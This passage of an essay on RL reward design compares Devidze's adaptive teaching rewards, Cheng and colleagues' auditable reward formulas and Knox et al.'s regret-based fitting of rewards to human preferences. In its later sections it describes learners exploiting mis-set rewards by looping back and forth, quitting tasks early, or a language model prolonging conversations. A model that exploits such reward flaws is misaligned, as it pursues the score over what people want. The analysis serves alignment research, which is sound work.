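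At first the learner chooses each action equally often, for an average of 6.5, and only D is below that. Once it stops choosing D, the average rises to 8.7 and C is now below it. After round 3 it always chooses A. In general, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of actions.

A reader would conclude from the round 1 reward that people are indifferent between A, B and C, and from the round 3 reward that they are indifferent between B, which is nearly as good as A, and D, which is worthless. The proof assumes that D keeps its penalty, but nothing requires this, because by round 2 the learner never chooses D, so D's score has no effect on the measure that the teacher maximises.

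A reader with all three rewards could work out how the actions rank, because the worst actions lose their reward first. But this depends on the actions' values. If A, B, C and D were worth 10, 2, 1 and 0, the average would be 3.25, and the first round would penalise B, C and D together. Training would then be over, and the reader couldn't tell which of the three is worst.

In practice, Devidze also requires the teacher's policy to remain optimal under every designed reward, so that the learner can safely optimise that reward. One experiment uses a grid of four rooms, where the true reward is 10 for a single action at the goal and 0 for everything else. The designed rewards gave credit for useful moves throughout the grid, and learners improved much faster than with the true reward or with designed rewards that stayed fixed. The advantage was larger for a group of learners that started with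 different bad habits. Since the rewards adapt to each learner's current policy, two learners with the same task can receive different rewards.

Devidze calls these rewards interpretable because they have a simple structure. In the four-room experiment, each reward is a list of only 40 numbers, one for each action in each of ten regions. A reader can quickly see which actions the list rewards, but not that the task is only to reach the goal.

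### Readable code and readable preferences

The formulas in Cheng and colleagues' work on household tasks are even easier to read. The example given earlier was

success + first × middle / 2 − last / 3.

The formula gives 1.25 to a successful attempt whose step scores average 0.5 in the first third, 1 in the middle third and 0 in the last third. If the last third averaged 1 instead, the total would fall to 0.92. If we treat the formula as a model of human preferences, it predicts that people will choose the attempt with the worse ending 58% of the time, but there is no reason to think anyone prefers a worse ending.

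The results also do not show that the penalty is useful. The table lists formulas from one of Cheng and colleagues' searches, with the success rate of the policy trained on each.

| Weight on success | Weight on late steps | Success rate on validation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 (the formula above) | 85.9% and 89.8% in two runs |
| 1 | −5 | 89.8% |
| 1 | +0.125 | 87.5% to 89.3% in four runs |
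| −0.83 | +0.025 | 0.2% |

If the other steps are equal, the formula in the second row scores a successful attempt with perfect late steps 4 points below a failed attempt whose late steps score 0. Taken literally, it predicts that people prefer the failure 98% of the time. Yet its policy did as well as any in the table. The step score only checks whether each action matches the label that the policy gave it, so a policy may do the task well while labelling its actions badly. The search clearly shows that success needs a positive weight, because a negative one is disastrous, but it doesn't show whether the weight on late steps should be positive or negative.

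Cheng and colleagues argue that short formulas built from understandable signals are "auditable", and recommend inspecting them before deployment because automatically generated rewards can contain unintended incentives. This is good advice, since an auditor could spot, without training anything, a product that falls to zero whenever one signal does or a formula that penalizes success. The auditor would also notice the weight of −5 and could ask what happens if a later policy finds an easier way to lower its late scores.

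But auditors have to bring their own knowledge of what people want. The first formula penalises good late steps, but auditors can't tell from it whether the penalty is a useful correction, an accident of the search or something people want. Cheng and colleagues have this problem too. They classify formulas as invalid if they put negative weights on positive signals, because such weights punish desirable behaviour, but their own example would be invalid by that definition.

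Nobody can read the InstructGPT reward models by inspecting their billions of parameters, but their scores predict people's choices fairly well. A designer who wants to read human preferences from a reward should therefore check how well it predicts those choices, and one who wants to find bad incentives should prefer short code. A short formula fitted to human choices, like the weighted sums that Shi and Knox propose, can both predict those choices and be inspected for bad incentives.

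### Label-fitted rewards are imperfect records too

A supporter of outcome training can reply that fitting a reward to labels has always produced hidden shaping too. The best argument for this comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The usual method assumes people compare two clips by the reward collected in each. Knox and colleagues consider what happens if people instead compare them by regret, or how much worse the choices in a clip are than the best available ones.

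Suppose a learner has to reach a goal and the true reward is −1 per step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. But in the second clip the learner wastes two steps and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4, compared with 0 in the first. The regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

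The fitting procedure assigns each step a number so that the totals explain people's choices. If people judge by regret, these numbers are the optimal advantages, which are 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. In the example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. The optimal advantage equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with each state's potential set to the best return available from it. Ng and colleagues had singled out this potential as especially helpful, because the immediate reward alone then shows which action is best. A designer who thinks the fitted reward only states the goal may therefore have a reward with about as much shaping as possible.

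Using the scores as a reward is harmless if the highest score in every state is exactly 0. The best possible return from any state is then also 0, and the learner can get it by always taking the highest-scoring action. Exact optimal advantages meet this condition, and Knox and colleagues prove that training on them leaves the same policies optimal as training on the true reward, whatever the discount factor. In their simulations, Q-learning learned faster from the fitted function than from the true reward. These results may help explain why RLHF works so well despite a doubtful assumption about how people choose.

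As in the earlier maze example, comparisons between clips of equal length don't fix the zero point, so the highest scores may not be 0. If every score is 1.5 higher, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so the learner can keep gaining reward by stepping back and forth forever. Scores that are too low cause problems in a task that should continue, such as patrolling a building. If even the best action scores −0.1, the learner will end the task as soon as it can.

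Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the fitted function in 1,080 simulated runs: training a policy on it as a reward, and taking the action with the highest score. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of them, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the optimal policy ends the task and whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total reward. Taking the highest-scoring action is safer, because adding a constant doesn't change which action that is. Another remedy is to let some clips continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moved the highest scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

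The fitted function also causes a problem if the environment changes. Suppose the shortest route goes through a door that is now locked. Pushing against the door used to be the best action, so the fitted function still gives it a reward of 0, while walking away to find another route gets −2 per step. The learner therefore pushes forever. Under the true reward of −1 per step, it would take the detour.

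All the choices in these experiments came from simulated people who judge by regret, so the results show what would happen if real people judged the same way. Earlier work by several of the same researchers found that regret explains real people's choices better than collected reward does, but Knox and colleagues say it doesn't describe everyone's preferences.

For language models trained on single answers, the distinction makes no practical difference to training, because there are no loops and the best answer to a prompt is the same either way. But it affects how to read the scores. On the regret view, a score measures how far an answer falls short of the best possible answer to that prompt. The best replies to a hopeless request and an easy one would both get 0, so the scores wouldn't show which user was better served. In long conversations, adding up the scores of successive answers could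 also bring back the problem of loops, rewarding the model for prolonging the conversation or cutting it short.

The reply does show that a reward function fitted to labels may not plainly record people's aims. But the shaping it describes comes from how people judge, so the fitted function can still predict their new choices, at least in the same environment. STARC also removes this kind of shaping, since the exact optimal advantages and the true reward rank all policies in that environment identically. By contrast, a correction made for a limited learner can make predictions about people worse, and recovering the original reward requires a record of the learner, its settings and its starting policy as well as the scores.
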